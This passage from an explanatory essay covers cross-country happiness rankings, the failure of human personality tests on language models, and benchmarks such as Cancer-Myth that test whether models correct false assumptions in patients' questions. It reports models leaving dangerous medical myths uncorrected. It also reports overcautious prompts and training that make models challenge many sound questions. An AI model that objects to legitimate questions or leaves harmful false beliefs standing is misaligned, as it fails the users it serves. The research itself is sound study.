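The chapter also gives a range of likely ranks for each country. Finland's is 1 to 1, Mexico's (ranked 12th) is 9 to 24, and Jamaica's (ranked 49th) is 30 to 73. Helliwell and colleagues advise readers to look at scores instead of ranks in the middle and lower parts of the list, because a small change in score can move a country many places. Gallup, which conducts the survey, says that averaging over three years allows "meaningful comparisons". But neither the averaging nor the ranges account for unequal steps or for differences in how people use the ladder, so Finland's range shows only that its average answer is almost certainly the highest.

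Scores in East Asia are slightly lower than income, health and other conditions would predict. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how people there think about and report the quality of their lives. Scores in Latin America are about half a point higher than predicted, and they say researchers have attributed this to various factors, including family and social life. Reporting could also be part of the explanation there, because Bond and Lang estimated low boundaries for Mexico and Colombia, although they used answers to a different question.

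### Choosing a claim the answers support

Someone who asks which country is happiest usually wants to know who tops the ranking, and an assistant should say so before adding what the ranking measures:

> Finland ranks first in the 2026 World Happiness Report. People there gave their lives the highest average rating, about 7.8 out of 10. The ranking measures how people judge their lives as a whole rather than how cheerful they feel. For positive emotions such as laughter and enjoyment, six of the top ten countries are in Latin America. People in different countries may also use the scale differently, so I wouldn't read much into small gaps.

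If the user asks whether Mexicans are happier than Germans, the assistant should say that the two countries are about level. Mexico scores 6.97 and Germany scores 6.88, and their likely ranks overlap almost completely.

Sweden ranks fifth and Nigeria 106th in the World Happiness Report, which is based on how people rate their lives. The World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014 instead asked people how happy they were. Nigeria ranked fifth and Sweden twelfth in that survey if happiness follows a bell curve, but the order changed on other scales. If asked which country is happier, the assistant should say that Swedes rate their lives much higher, but that the evidence is mixed on whether Swedes or Nigerians feel happier.

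The safest claims are about the answers themselves. "In group B, 25 per cent said they were very happy, compared with 21 per cent in group A" is true whatever the size of the steps. With the full table of answers, an assistant can also check whether one country has the larger share at or above every step. If it does, no rescoring that keeps the answers in order will reverse the averages. An assistant can also compare medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle on any scale that keeps the same order. But on an eleven-step ladder, many pairs of countries will have the same median step.

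Even published averages can support such a claim when the gap is large. Finland's average of 7.764 requires at least 62 per cent of the answers there to be step 5 or higher, even if everyone else chose step 4. Afghanistan's average of 1.446 limits that share to at most 29 per cent. An assistant asked whether Finns or Afghans are more satisfied with their lives should say Finns, without a warning about ordinal scales.

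## Human personality tests given to language models

Finns and Afghans may use the steps of a life-satisfaction ladder differently, but people in both countries can be satisfied with their lives. In a comparison between an AI system and people, the AI system may not have the trait at all. Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How extraverted are you compared with the average person?" The assistant could fill in a personality questionnaire and compare its score with a published average for people. That would answer the question only if the assistant can have extraversion and the questionnaire measures it in the assistant as it does in people.

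Researchers who test language models often use questionnaires for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). People rate statements about themselves, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers put the same statements into a prompt and record which option the model picks. Some statements don't apply well to a model, such as "I like to go to parties", an example given in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026).

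In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

### One statement in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues discuss the Big Five questionnaire item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which psychologists wrote to measure openness. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on openness and no loading above 0.22 on any other trait. When an item and a trait are both standardised, the squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so openness explained 36 per cent.

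They then gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times. The statement's loading on openness was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in its scores. Its loading on neuroticism was 0.24, so in GPT-4 the statement measured openness no better than neuroticism.

A weakness of this comparison is that the 470 people differed from one another, while the hundred sets of answers all came from one model and differed only through random sampling. If one person took the test a hundred times, her answers would also vary for reasons that had little to do with how open she was. Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they call it disputable to treat a model as a population.

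Other studies do not rely on chance variation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had three models answer as a hundred different characters, such as someone who loves to hike. In people's answers, the questionnaire items sort into five groups, one for each trait, but they did not do so in any of the models' answers. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and did not find the five traits either. Four of the traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

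The questionnaires thus lack configural invariance between people and language models, meaning that the same items don't measure the same constructs in both. Sühr and colleagues could not test for equal loadings and intercepts because the five-trait model didn't fit the language models' answers. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises against comparing average scores between people and language models without scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answers. The user's question about extraversion doesn't meet that standard, because even configural invariance, the first requirement, is missing.

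The World Values Survey dispute showed that a failed invariance test doesn't always rule out a comparison. The case against comparing people with language models on personality tests is stronger because researchers can see what goes wrong in the answers.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Many questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions. Someone who agrees that she is talkative should disagree that she is quiet. Researchers reverse the score for the second statement, so that 2 becomes 4, and then average the two scores. The invented respondents below show possible results.

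| | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "I am talkative" | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Answer to "I am quiet" | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extraversion from the first statement | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Extraversion from the second statement | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Extraversion from both | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The person gets the same score from either statement. Model A tends to answer with high numbers and model B with low ones, whatever the statement. A therefore scores as more extraverted than B on the first statement, less extraverted on the second, and equally extraverted on both together. A researcher could make either model look more extraverted by choosing which statements to use.

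Meyer and colleagues describe such answers with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here x is the answer, m is the middle of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The sign k is +1 for statements like "I am talkative" and −1 for statements like "I am quiet". The response bias b is a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of content, and ε is noise. A respondent's average answer is therefore θ + b on the first kind of statement and 2m − θ + b on the second. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is

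var(b) − var(θ).

The correlation ρ between the two averages is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. With enough statements for the noise to average out, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, presenting each statement in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements describing extraversion tended to agree less with statements describing introversion (a correlation of −0.75), but models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other (+0.81). Across the five traits, the correlation between opposing statements ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias towards agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content therefore accounted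 for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models.

Five of the models gave the same number for every statement, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, because keeping only reversed statements without negation hardly changed it.

A person who agrees that she is talkative will usually disagree that she is quiet. A model that agrees more strongly than other models that it is talkative will probably also agree more strongly that it is quiet. Its answer is then poor evidence of how talkative it is, and the same rating means different things for the person and the model.

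The 81 to 90 per cent refers to differences between models, so it doesn't prove that the models have no extraversion. If all 56 were equally extraverted, bias would explain nearly all the differences in their scores. But after Meyer and colleagues separated out the bias, the models clustered near the middle of the scale on every trait. A respondent who ignores the statements' content also scores there, as models A and B do.

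A model that answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5 will score close to 3 on a balanced questionnaire. This resembles an ordinary person's result. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. An AI system could therefore easily make the mistake of answering the user's question with "about average".

Researchers also cannot correct the scores by assuming that all models are too agreeable. The three models in the 2023 study leaned towards agreement, but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer "no", whether or not "no" meant agreement. Meyer and colleagues found models that leaned each way.

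Response bias is smaller in more capable models. Among the ten proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested in spring 2026, typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on extraversion. Newer models may well show less bias. Even if a model had none, researchers would still need evidence that its extraversion score reflected extraversion.

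### Consistent answers without a trait

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a test's items go together. With k items and an average correlation of r between them, the standardised version is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha values above about 0.7 usually count as acceptable. But answers can correlate because of a shared bias as well as a shared trait. Suppose ten statements are all worded so that a higher number means more of the trait, and models differ only in how much they favour high numbers. If the average correlation between statements is 0.61, alpha is 0.94, which looks excellent.

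If five of the ten statements pointed the other way and the models kept the same answering habits, the 20 pairs of statements that point the same way would still correlate at 0.61 after reverse scoring, but the 25 opposed pairs would correlate at −0.61. The average correlation would be about −0.07 and alpha would be negative, so the test would no longer appear reliable.

Meyer and colleagues found that language models answered less consistently on instruments with a larger share of reversed items. They tested 29 instruments on personality and risk-taking, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A model that prefers option B, for example, may choose it whether B is the risky lottery or the safe one. When all or nearly all of an instrument's items pointed the same way, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the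 average correlation fell to about zero. The proportion of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 in people.

Answers can also have a high alpha when a factor model doesn't fit them. In the 2023 study, Llama 2's answers had an average alpha of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for people. But a factor model with one factor per trait had a comparative fit index of 0.49 for Llama 2, well below the usual standard of 0.95. The index for people was also below the standard, at 0.79. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts raised the index for people to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's from 0.78 to 0.55.

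### Scores and behaviour

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), giving 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods that models recommended to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. For morality, they looked at the advice models gave on everyday dilemmas.

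The questionnaires did well by some conventional standards. Answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the statements, though less so when they reversed the order of the options, and scores on the different questionnaires were related in the expected ways. But the scores didn't match behaviour in any of the three areas. For sexism and racism, some of the correlations were negative, so a company that chose a model for its low sexism score might get one that wrote more stereotyped letters, and would still need to check the letters themselves. The study covered only 17 models and one task for each construct, so the questionnaires might still predict other behaviour.

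Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, found a similar gap for the Big Five in eight open models. They calculated how likely each model was to answer real user questions with replies that expressed each trait. Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the ranking based on replies averaged only 0.26 and 0.11. Each correlation is based on only five traits, and the results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but the average gap is large.

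Song and colleagues suggest that a model can give matching answers to statements about the same trait because the questionnaires make it obvious what they measure. This is compatible with the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found, because that bias explains why answers differ between models.

Some of the evidence is positive. Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. The study's prompts included descriptions of random characters, so the result is good evidence that some models can play a described character consistently. But a user who asks how extraverted the assistant is wants to know about the assistant when nobody has given it a character.

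### Differences that do exist between models

Models still differ from one another. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good each word's meaning is. They split the variation in ratings into differences between words that the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. On average, the distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine.

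A model's particular views on one scale were also easier to predict from its own views on the other scales than from other models' views. This is good evidence of stable differences that response bias can't explain. Wulff also worked on the study of 56 models, and the two results don't conflict, because models can differ reliably in how they judge words without differing in extraversion. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything else that models do.

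Models' answers to human questionnaires also have their own structure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Models towards one end agreed more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those towards the other agreed more with socially desirable statements. Scores on an empathy questionnaire had a correlation of 0.95 with this dimension, so a difference between two models' empathy scores may mostly reflect how readily each claims an inner life.

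That interpretation is only partial, because human ratings of the statements' content explained 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly each statement was related to the dimension. The researchers also stress that agreeing with a statement about an experience doesn't show that a model has the experience.

One possible remedy is to write questionnaires for models. Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five statements could adequately cover their traits in models only if researchers adapted the wording. But they still did not find five traits with the adapted questionnaire, and differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores.

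Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, dropped the human traits. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and worded about half the rating-scale statements in reverse. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which he called responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors reappeared when he split the data in half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

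Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' own answers was 0.09. Human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, with a correlation of 0.63, but the human ratings of guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own answers. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below average on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation between human ratings and the models' own answers, at 0.40, though with only 25 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70.

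Even consistent answers to a questionnaire about relevant behaviour may reveal little about how a model behaves, which limits what an assistant can offer in place of a personality score. "I'd say I'm fairly outgoing" avoids a false number, but it is still a self-description, and Contreras found self-descriptions unreliable.

### Questions about a model that have answers

A question about a model's behaviour is well posed if it specifies something the model does and the setting in which it does it. Suppose a researcher sends the same 200 messages about a bad day at work to two models. One replies with a question in 140 cases (70 per cent) and the other in 90 (45 per cent), a gap far too large to put down to chance. She could also send the messages to people, count their questions in the same way and compare them with the models, all without deciding whether models can be extraverted.

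A question about how often a model makes a certain choice needs to specify a fairly specific setting. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and measured how often each model picked the option at one end of a cultural dimension, such as the secular rather than the religious option. The models stayed in broadly the same order when the researchers changed the topic, the model's assigned role, the language or the randomness of its answers, but the percentages could shift by more than 20 points. "Which model chooses the secular option more often?" therefore has a more general answer than "How often does this model choose it?", which depends heavily on the scenarios.

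Users often use personality words to ask about behaviour. If someone asks which of two models is chattier, and the assistant has word counts for their replies to the same prompts, it should give the counts. Objecting that personality tests may not be valid would be a mistake, because the question doesn't depend on one. If asked which model scored higher on a named questionnaire, the assistant should also answer, as long as it doesn't present the score as a trait.

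The evidence doesn't establish that models have no lasting dispositions, and an assistant shouldn't claim that it does. What researchers have shown is that the usual scores don't put models and people on a common scale. When a user asks how extraverted it is compared with the average person, the assistant could reply:

> I can't give you a meaningful comparison. I could fill in a personality test, but language models' answers to these tests don't work the way people's do. For example, a model may agree both that it is outgoing and that it is shy. My impression of how I behave may also be inaccurate. If you want to know what I'm like to talk to, you could try a few typical conversations with me and see how much I write or how often I ask you questions.

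## Patients' questions with false assumptions: detection and false alarms

A user who asks an assistant how extraverted it is compared with other people assumes that the same test can measure extraversion in an AI system and a person. Most research on questions with false assumptions deals with errors that are easier to check, and some of the most detailed comes from medicine. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose mother has lymphoma. Her companions have told her that the disease is too advanced to treat, and the user asks what to expect. A chatbot replied with sensible advice on palliative and hospice care. But doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, so the reply could lead the family to give up treatment that would have helped.

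Developers usually try to catch such errors by having the system list what the question assumes, check each assumption against evidence, and then either answer the question or correct the assumption. The lymphoma question assumes that the mother has lymphoma, that it is advanced, and that nobody can treat it at that stage. The system has to take the family's word for the diagnosis and the stage, but it can look up whether advanced lymphoma is treatable.

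### Correcting an empty answer

The method goes back to database research in the 1970s. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) describes CO-OP, a program that answered English questions about the contents of a database. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a typical system of the time which students failed a course, CIS500, in spring 1977. The system returns "Nil". She asks whether anyone failed and gets "No", then asks how many passed and gets "Zero". She learns that the course didn't run that spring only when she asks whether it did. Every answer is true, but "Nil" suggests that everyone passed.

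Kaplan noticed that people's questions also reveal beliefs he called presumptions, which follow from all but one of the possible direct answers. These aren't strictly presuppositions, because the remaining answer can be correct even if the belief is false. For example, "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them. If Sandy didn't, "No" is still correct, but someone who knew that would have no reason to ask. A system that only checks whether its answer is true will leave false presumptions uncorrected.

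The CO-OP program treated a question as a set of linked groups. In "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?", the groups are students, Fs, linguistics and courses. If the search found nothing, the program searched for connected parts of the question, such as "linguistics courses" or "students that got Fs", and reported the smallest part that had no matches. The user might learn that the database contained no linguistics courses. The program needed no knowledge of universities because it took the assumptions from the question's wording and checked them against the database.

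CO-OP's check worked only for assumptions that something exists, and only when the original search came back empty. In Kaplan's sample session, a user asks for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, assuming that there is only one. CO-OP lists several people without comment, which is harmless. The lack of comment would do harm if someone asked which of two departments gave higher average grades, and one marked out of 10 and the other out of 20. The search would return an answer, so CO-OP would not check the scales.

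### False assumptions in ordinary questions

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) studied about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in 25 per cent. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't. Another made a faulty comparison, asking what uses the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte disk. Nothing does, because the advertised and displayed capacities use different definitions of a gigabyte.

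The annotators relied on the forum's most popular reply to decide whether an assumption was false. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 75 per cent of questions at first, and a third person settled the rest. Some disagreements were about how false an assumption has to be to count. For example, one user asked how insects survive winter with such short lives, but some insects live for a long time. Another team using the same forum counted only 10 per cent of questions as flawed, because it left out assumptions that were only partly wrong.

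Yu and colleagues then trained language models to detect the flawed questions. They scored detection from 0 to 100, giving flawed and sound questions equal weight. The best model scored 67 when it had to find evidence in Wikipedia and 76 when it could read the popular reply. People scored 71 when they searched the web and 85 with the reply. Both people and models did better when someone else had found the evidence.

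An analysis of the false assumptions that the model missed also supports this. In 42 per cent of cases the search found pages on the wrong topic, in 32 per cent it found the right topic but nothing about the assumption, and in 12 per cent it found relevant evidence that was too indirect. Search tools and models have improved a great deal since 2023, but better tools won't remove every difficulty. When people searched for themselves, 23 per cent of their errors came from web pages that contradicted each other, and 34 per cent came from ambiguity in the question or in what the writer had assumed.

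### The Cancer-Myth test

Zhu and colleagues began with 25 questions from the website of a cancer support organisation. Three oncologists rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13, while the organisation's social workers averaged 3.20. But the oncologists noticed that the models often gave helpful advice without correcting a patient's mistaken belief.

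For a larger test, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models write patients' questions that took the myths for granted. A model answered each question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer corrected the myth. The researchers kept only the questions whose answers missed the false assumption entirely, and gave 888 of them to physicians. The physicians confirmed both the false assumption and its correction in 585, which became the test. They found no false assumption in another 150, which the researchers used to measure false alarms. The researchers discarded the rest.

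Of the 17 models, GPT-5 did best, fully correcting the false assumption in 42.1 per cent of the 585 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41.4 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0 per cent. All 17 models did badly on questions that assumed that no treatment was available or that a particular side effect was certain, such as needing a permanent colostomy bag after colorectal cancer.

These figures don't show how often models miss a false belief in ordinary use, because the test contains only questions that an earlier model had already failed. GPT-4o corrected just 5.8 per cent, but about half of the candidate questions came from runs that selected questions it had got wrong. It did far better in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), which tested models in German with questions about politicians who had supposedly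 appeared at a rival party's conference, for example to teach a language course. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption 84 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Mistral 7B did so 2 per cent of the time. These falsehoods were deliberately blatant, so an assistant that catches them may still miss a plausible medical myth, or a similarly subtle error such as comparing two crime rates that count different things.

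### Follow-up questions and stronger wording

Patients often ask follow-up questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses 2,437 Reddit conversations between patients and physicians. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85 per cent of misconceptions in patients' first questions, twice GPT-5's rate on Cancer-Myth. Within two follow-up questions, the rate fell to roughly 50 per cent.

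One reason is that the models' earlier mistakes led to later ones. An earlier paper on the same conversations, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), reports that a wrong answer was between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer. That alone is weak evidence, since a difficult conversation could cause both errors. But Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' and found that much of the decline came from errors carried forward. An assistant that ranks two groups using figures that can't be compared in its first reply may therefore go on to explain that ranking in its second.

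The wording of a question also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests with five levels of presupposition. The weakest asked neutrally whether the claim was true. Stronger versions hinted at belief in the claim, took it for granted, asked for an article supporting it, or demanded one with citations.

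Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims on average. At the strongest level, the failure rate rose to between 37 and 70 per cent. Part of that rise may come from models following instructions rather than accepting the claim, since a user who demands a persuasive article has asked for one side of the argument, but the article will still mislead a reader who trusts it.

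Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and its effect on accuracy for true claims varied by model. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55 to 67 per cent on false claims but fell from 77 to 70 per cent on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. Reasoning also made neutral answers rarer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported false claims, and found doubts in the written reasoning in 57 per cent of them. The user often gets a confident answer despite such doubts.

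Questions about groups also vary in how strongly they assume a claim. "Why does Sweden have the highest rape rate in Europe?" assumes that it does, while "Does Sweden have the highest rape rate in Europe?" doesn't. A test of an assistant should include both, because an assistant that answers the open version well may still answer the loaded one badly.

### More corrections and more false alarms

Telling a model to watch for false assumptions can help it correct them, but can also make it object to sound questions. Zhu and colleagues produced such instructions with GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. According to their summary, this raised the share of false assumptions corrected to 80 per cent. But the models then objected to 41 per cent of the 150 sound questions, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a relative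 10 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's correction rate for false assumptions rose from 41 to 88 per cent, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 32 per cent. GPT-4o's correction rate reached 68 per cent, with false alarms at 41 per cent. In another test, several copies of GPT-4o discussed each case as a medical team. Adding a member to look for false assumptions raised the team's correction rate from 2 to 81 per cent, but the team then objected to 65 per cent of the sound questions.

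How much false alarms matter depends on how many questions are flawed in the first place. If p is the share of questions that are flawed, d the share of flawed questions that the system detects, and f the share of sound questions that it wrongly challenges, then the share of its objections that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 25 per cent of questions are flawed, as on the Reddit forum, and the system catches 80 per cent of flawed questions but also objects to 41 per cent of sound ones, as with the cancer questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would catch 200 of the 250 flawed ones and object to about 308 of the 750 sound ones. Only 200 of its roughly 508 objections, or 39 per cent, would be correct. This illustration combines two datasets, and nobody has measured the result directly.

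The true share of flawed questions may be lower. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and classed about 13 per cent as flawed. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21 per cent. If it were 13 per cent, only 23 per cent of the objections in the example would be correct.

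Wang and colleagues also gave Cancer-Myth questions to Gemini 3 Flash, a later model than any in the original study. Without special instructions, it corrected 29 per cent of the false assumptions. The table shows the results after they optimised the model's prompt, and the share of objections that would be correct at each of the two rates of flawed questions.

| System | Flawed questions corrected | Sound questions challenged | Objections correct if 25% are flawed | Objections correct if 13% are flawed |
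|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary prompt | 41% | 4% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optimised prompt | 88% | 32% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary prompt | 29% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, optimised on flawed questions only | 97% | 75% | 30% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, optimised on flawed and sound questions | 50% | 3% | 85% | 71% |

The two studies used different judges and marking schemes, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure of 100 per cent is also uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash challenged none of 100 sound questions, but its true false-alarm rate could easily be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, about 59 per cent of its objections would be correct if 13 per cent of questions were flawed.

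False alarms are probably less common in ordinary use than in these tests. The sound questions in Cancer-Myth are all failed attempts to write flawed ones, so they are unusually easy to mistake for flawed questions. An assistant that wrongly challenges a third of them might challenge a much smaller share of questions about how to prepare for a scan, for example.

### Weighing a missed error against a false alarm

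A system can be useful even if only a small share of its objections are correct. If 13 per cent of questions contain a false assumption, switching Gemini 2.5 Pro to its optimised prompt would correct about 61 more false assumptions per 1,000 questions and cause about 244 more false alarms. Leaving aside the model's lower scores on other medical tests with that prompt, the switch is worthwhile if missing a false assumption does at least four times as much harm as a false alarm.

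In the lymphoma case it plainly does, if the false alarm only adds an unnecessary sentence of caution. But some false alarms are worse. A patient whose doctor has correctly said that surgery is the only option could lose valuable time if an assistant told her otherwise. For a question about which of two countries is happier, neither error is likely to be serious, but an assistant that objects to four sound questions for every flawed one will soon annoy its users.

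Wang and colleagues combined performance on flawed and sound questions into one score out of 5, weighting them by how common each kind is. They concluded that simply answering the question was the best method overall. The weighting usefully corrects for tests that contain mostly flawed questions, but the score treats a point lost on a dangerous myth the same as a point lost on a harmless question. For Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, simply answering and the prompt optimised on both kinds of question each averaged 4.65 across the different amounts of outside evidence that the model had. The optimised prompt is the better choice there if missing a cancer myth is worse than adding a needless caveat.

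### Why systems reject true assumptions

Most of the false alarms seem to come from the checking step. Wang and colleagues tested this step separately by giving models a correct list of each question's assumptions and asking whether each assumption was true. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions about cancer but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With web search, it still accepted only 36 of the true ones.

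The model did better on simple facts, such as who was whose parent. It accepted 74 per cent of the true assumptions in that set, or 76 per cent with web search. The smaller models in the study accepted fewer than half in every setting. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' tendency to reject whatever they can't prove.

A longer list of assumptions makes this worse. If a sound question rests on k assumptions and the checker wrongly rejects each with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

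1 − (1 − r)^k.

If a checker wrongly flags each true assumption 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a question with four true assumptions has about a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm, and one with eight has about a 34 per cent chance. A system that lists every assumption therefore needs a very accurate checker, or a rule for ignoring assumptions that wouldn't affect the answer.

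Using the full procedure of listing and checking assumptions, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 57 per cent of flawed cancer questions but also challenged 32 per cent of sound ones. With the prompt optimised on both kinds of question, it corrected 50 per cent of the flawed ones and raised a tenth as many false alarms. Detection can therefore improve without many more false alarms, provided developers include sound questions when they tune the system.

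The sound questions used in training probably have to resemble the flawed ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on flawed questions about cancer and sound questions from a general collection. It corrected 89 per cent of the flawed cancer questions but objected to all 100 sound ones. The training had probably taught it to object whenever someone mentioned cancer. Similarly, an assistant trained on faulty comparisons between countries and sound questions about cooking might refuse to compare countries at all.

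### Checking for a common measure

Suppose a patient asks which of two hospitals has more infections after hip operations, and hospital A reports infections in 3.0 per cent of patients and hospital B in 1.8 per cent. The patient assumes that both hospitals perform the operation and that infections sometimes follow. A search like CO-OP's would confirm both assumptions. But an assistant that answers from the two percentages also assumes that the hospitals count infections in the same way. A system that lists only the assumptions in the patient's wording will miss this one.

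The evidence is also hard to find, because there is unlikely to be a web page about whether the two hospitals' figures are comparable. Hospital A may state on its website that it follows patients for 30 days after the operation, and hospital B may state on its own that it counts only infections that appear before the patient goes home. The assistant has to put the two statements together to see the problem. This resembles the cases in CREPE where the search found relevant evidence that was too indirect for the model to use.

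The checking step therefore needs a more specific task than deciding whether two figures are comparable, such as looking for evidence on several narrower points.

| What the comparison assumes | Evidence to look for | An earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures count the same thing | Each source's definitions and counting rules | Swedish police count each repeated rape as a separate offence |
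| Both cover similar people | Age limits, sampling methods and response rates | Some national IQ samples contain too many children |
| The measure works alike in both groups | Invariance tests, or each group's answers to every item | Personality statements that sort into five traits in people but not in language models |
| Any mismatch is too small to change the answer | A recalculation under one set of rules, or an estimate of the bias | Sweden's reported rapes fell by three quarters under German rules |

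The check may show that the figures are comparable, show that they aren't, or be inconclusive. It will usually be inconclusive, because few sources discuss whether their figures can be compared with someone else's. A checker that rejects every comparison it can't prove valid would therefore object to almost all of them. One that objects only when figures are proven not to be comparable would accept the national IQ figures, because nobody has tested those for invariance.

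An assistant can often get further by working out how large a mismatch would have to be. If B's true rate under A's rules were also 3.0 per cent, B's figure of 1.8 per cent would have to leave out 40 per cent of its infections. In general, if the higher published rate is a and the lower one is b, the source with the lower rate would have to miss a share

1 − b/a

of its cases to hide a tie. Missing 40 per cent is quite possible if patients go home after a few days. If B had reported 0.1 per cent, it would have to miss about 97 per cent, and the assistant could say with much more confidence that A's rate was higher.

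With both hospitals' notes, an assistant could reply:

> Hospital A reports more infections than Hospital B, 3.0% against 1.8%, but A counts infections that appear up to 30 days after the operation, while B counts only those that appear before patients go home. If B misses about 40% of its infections this way, its 30-day rate would also be about 3.0%. You could ask B whether it has a 30-day figure.

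The assistant should also consider which way a mismatch biases the comparison. If B had reported 4 per cent, the assistant should simply say that B's rate is higher, because B's way of counting can only make its figure too low.

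## Benchmarks of unanswerable questions: whether models decline to answer

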